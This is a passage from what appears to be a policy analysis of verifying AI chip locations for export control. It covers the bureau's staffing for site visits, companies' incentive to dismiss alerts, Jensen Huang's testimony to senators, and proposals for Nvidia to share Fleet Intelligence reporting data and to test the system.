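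The bureau's planned increase from 25 to 65 officials abroad would cover the visits in the first scenario, though those officials have other work. In both scenarios, the companies would do most of the sorting of alerts, and they have a reason to explain away alerts about good customers. The bureau would need to recheck a sample of the alerts the companies dismissed.

Huang told senators on 3 December that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and promised to share information with the government (Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*). Nvidia could start by telling the bureau how many of the 100,000 chips already using Fleet Intelligence stop reporting each month, and why. Officials could then estimate the false alarm rate before they write the rule. They could also have independent testers try to fool the system with chips whose real location is known.
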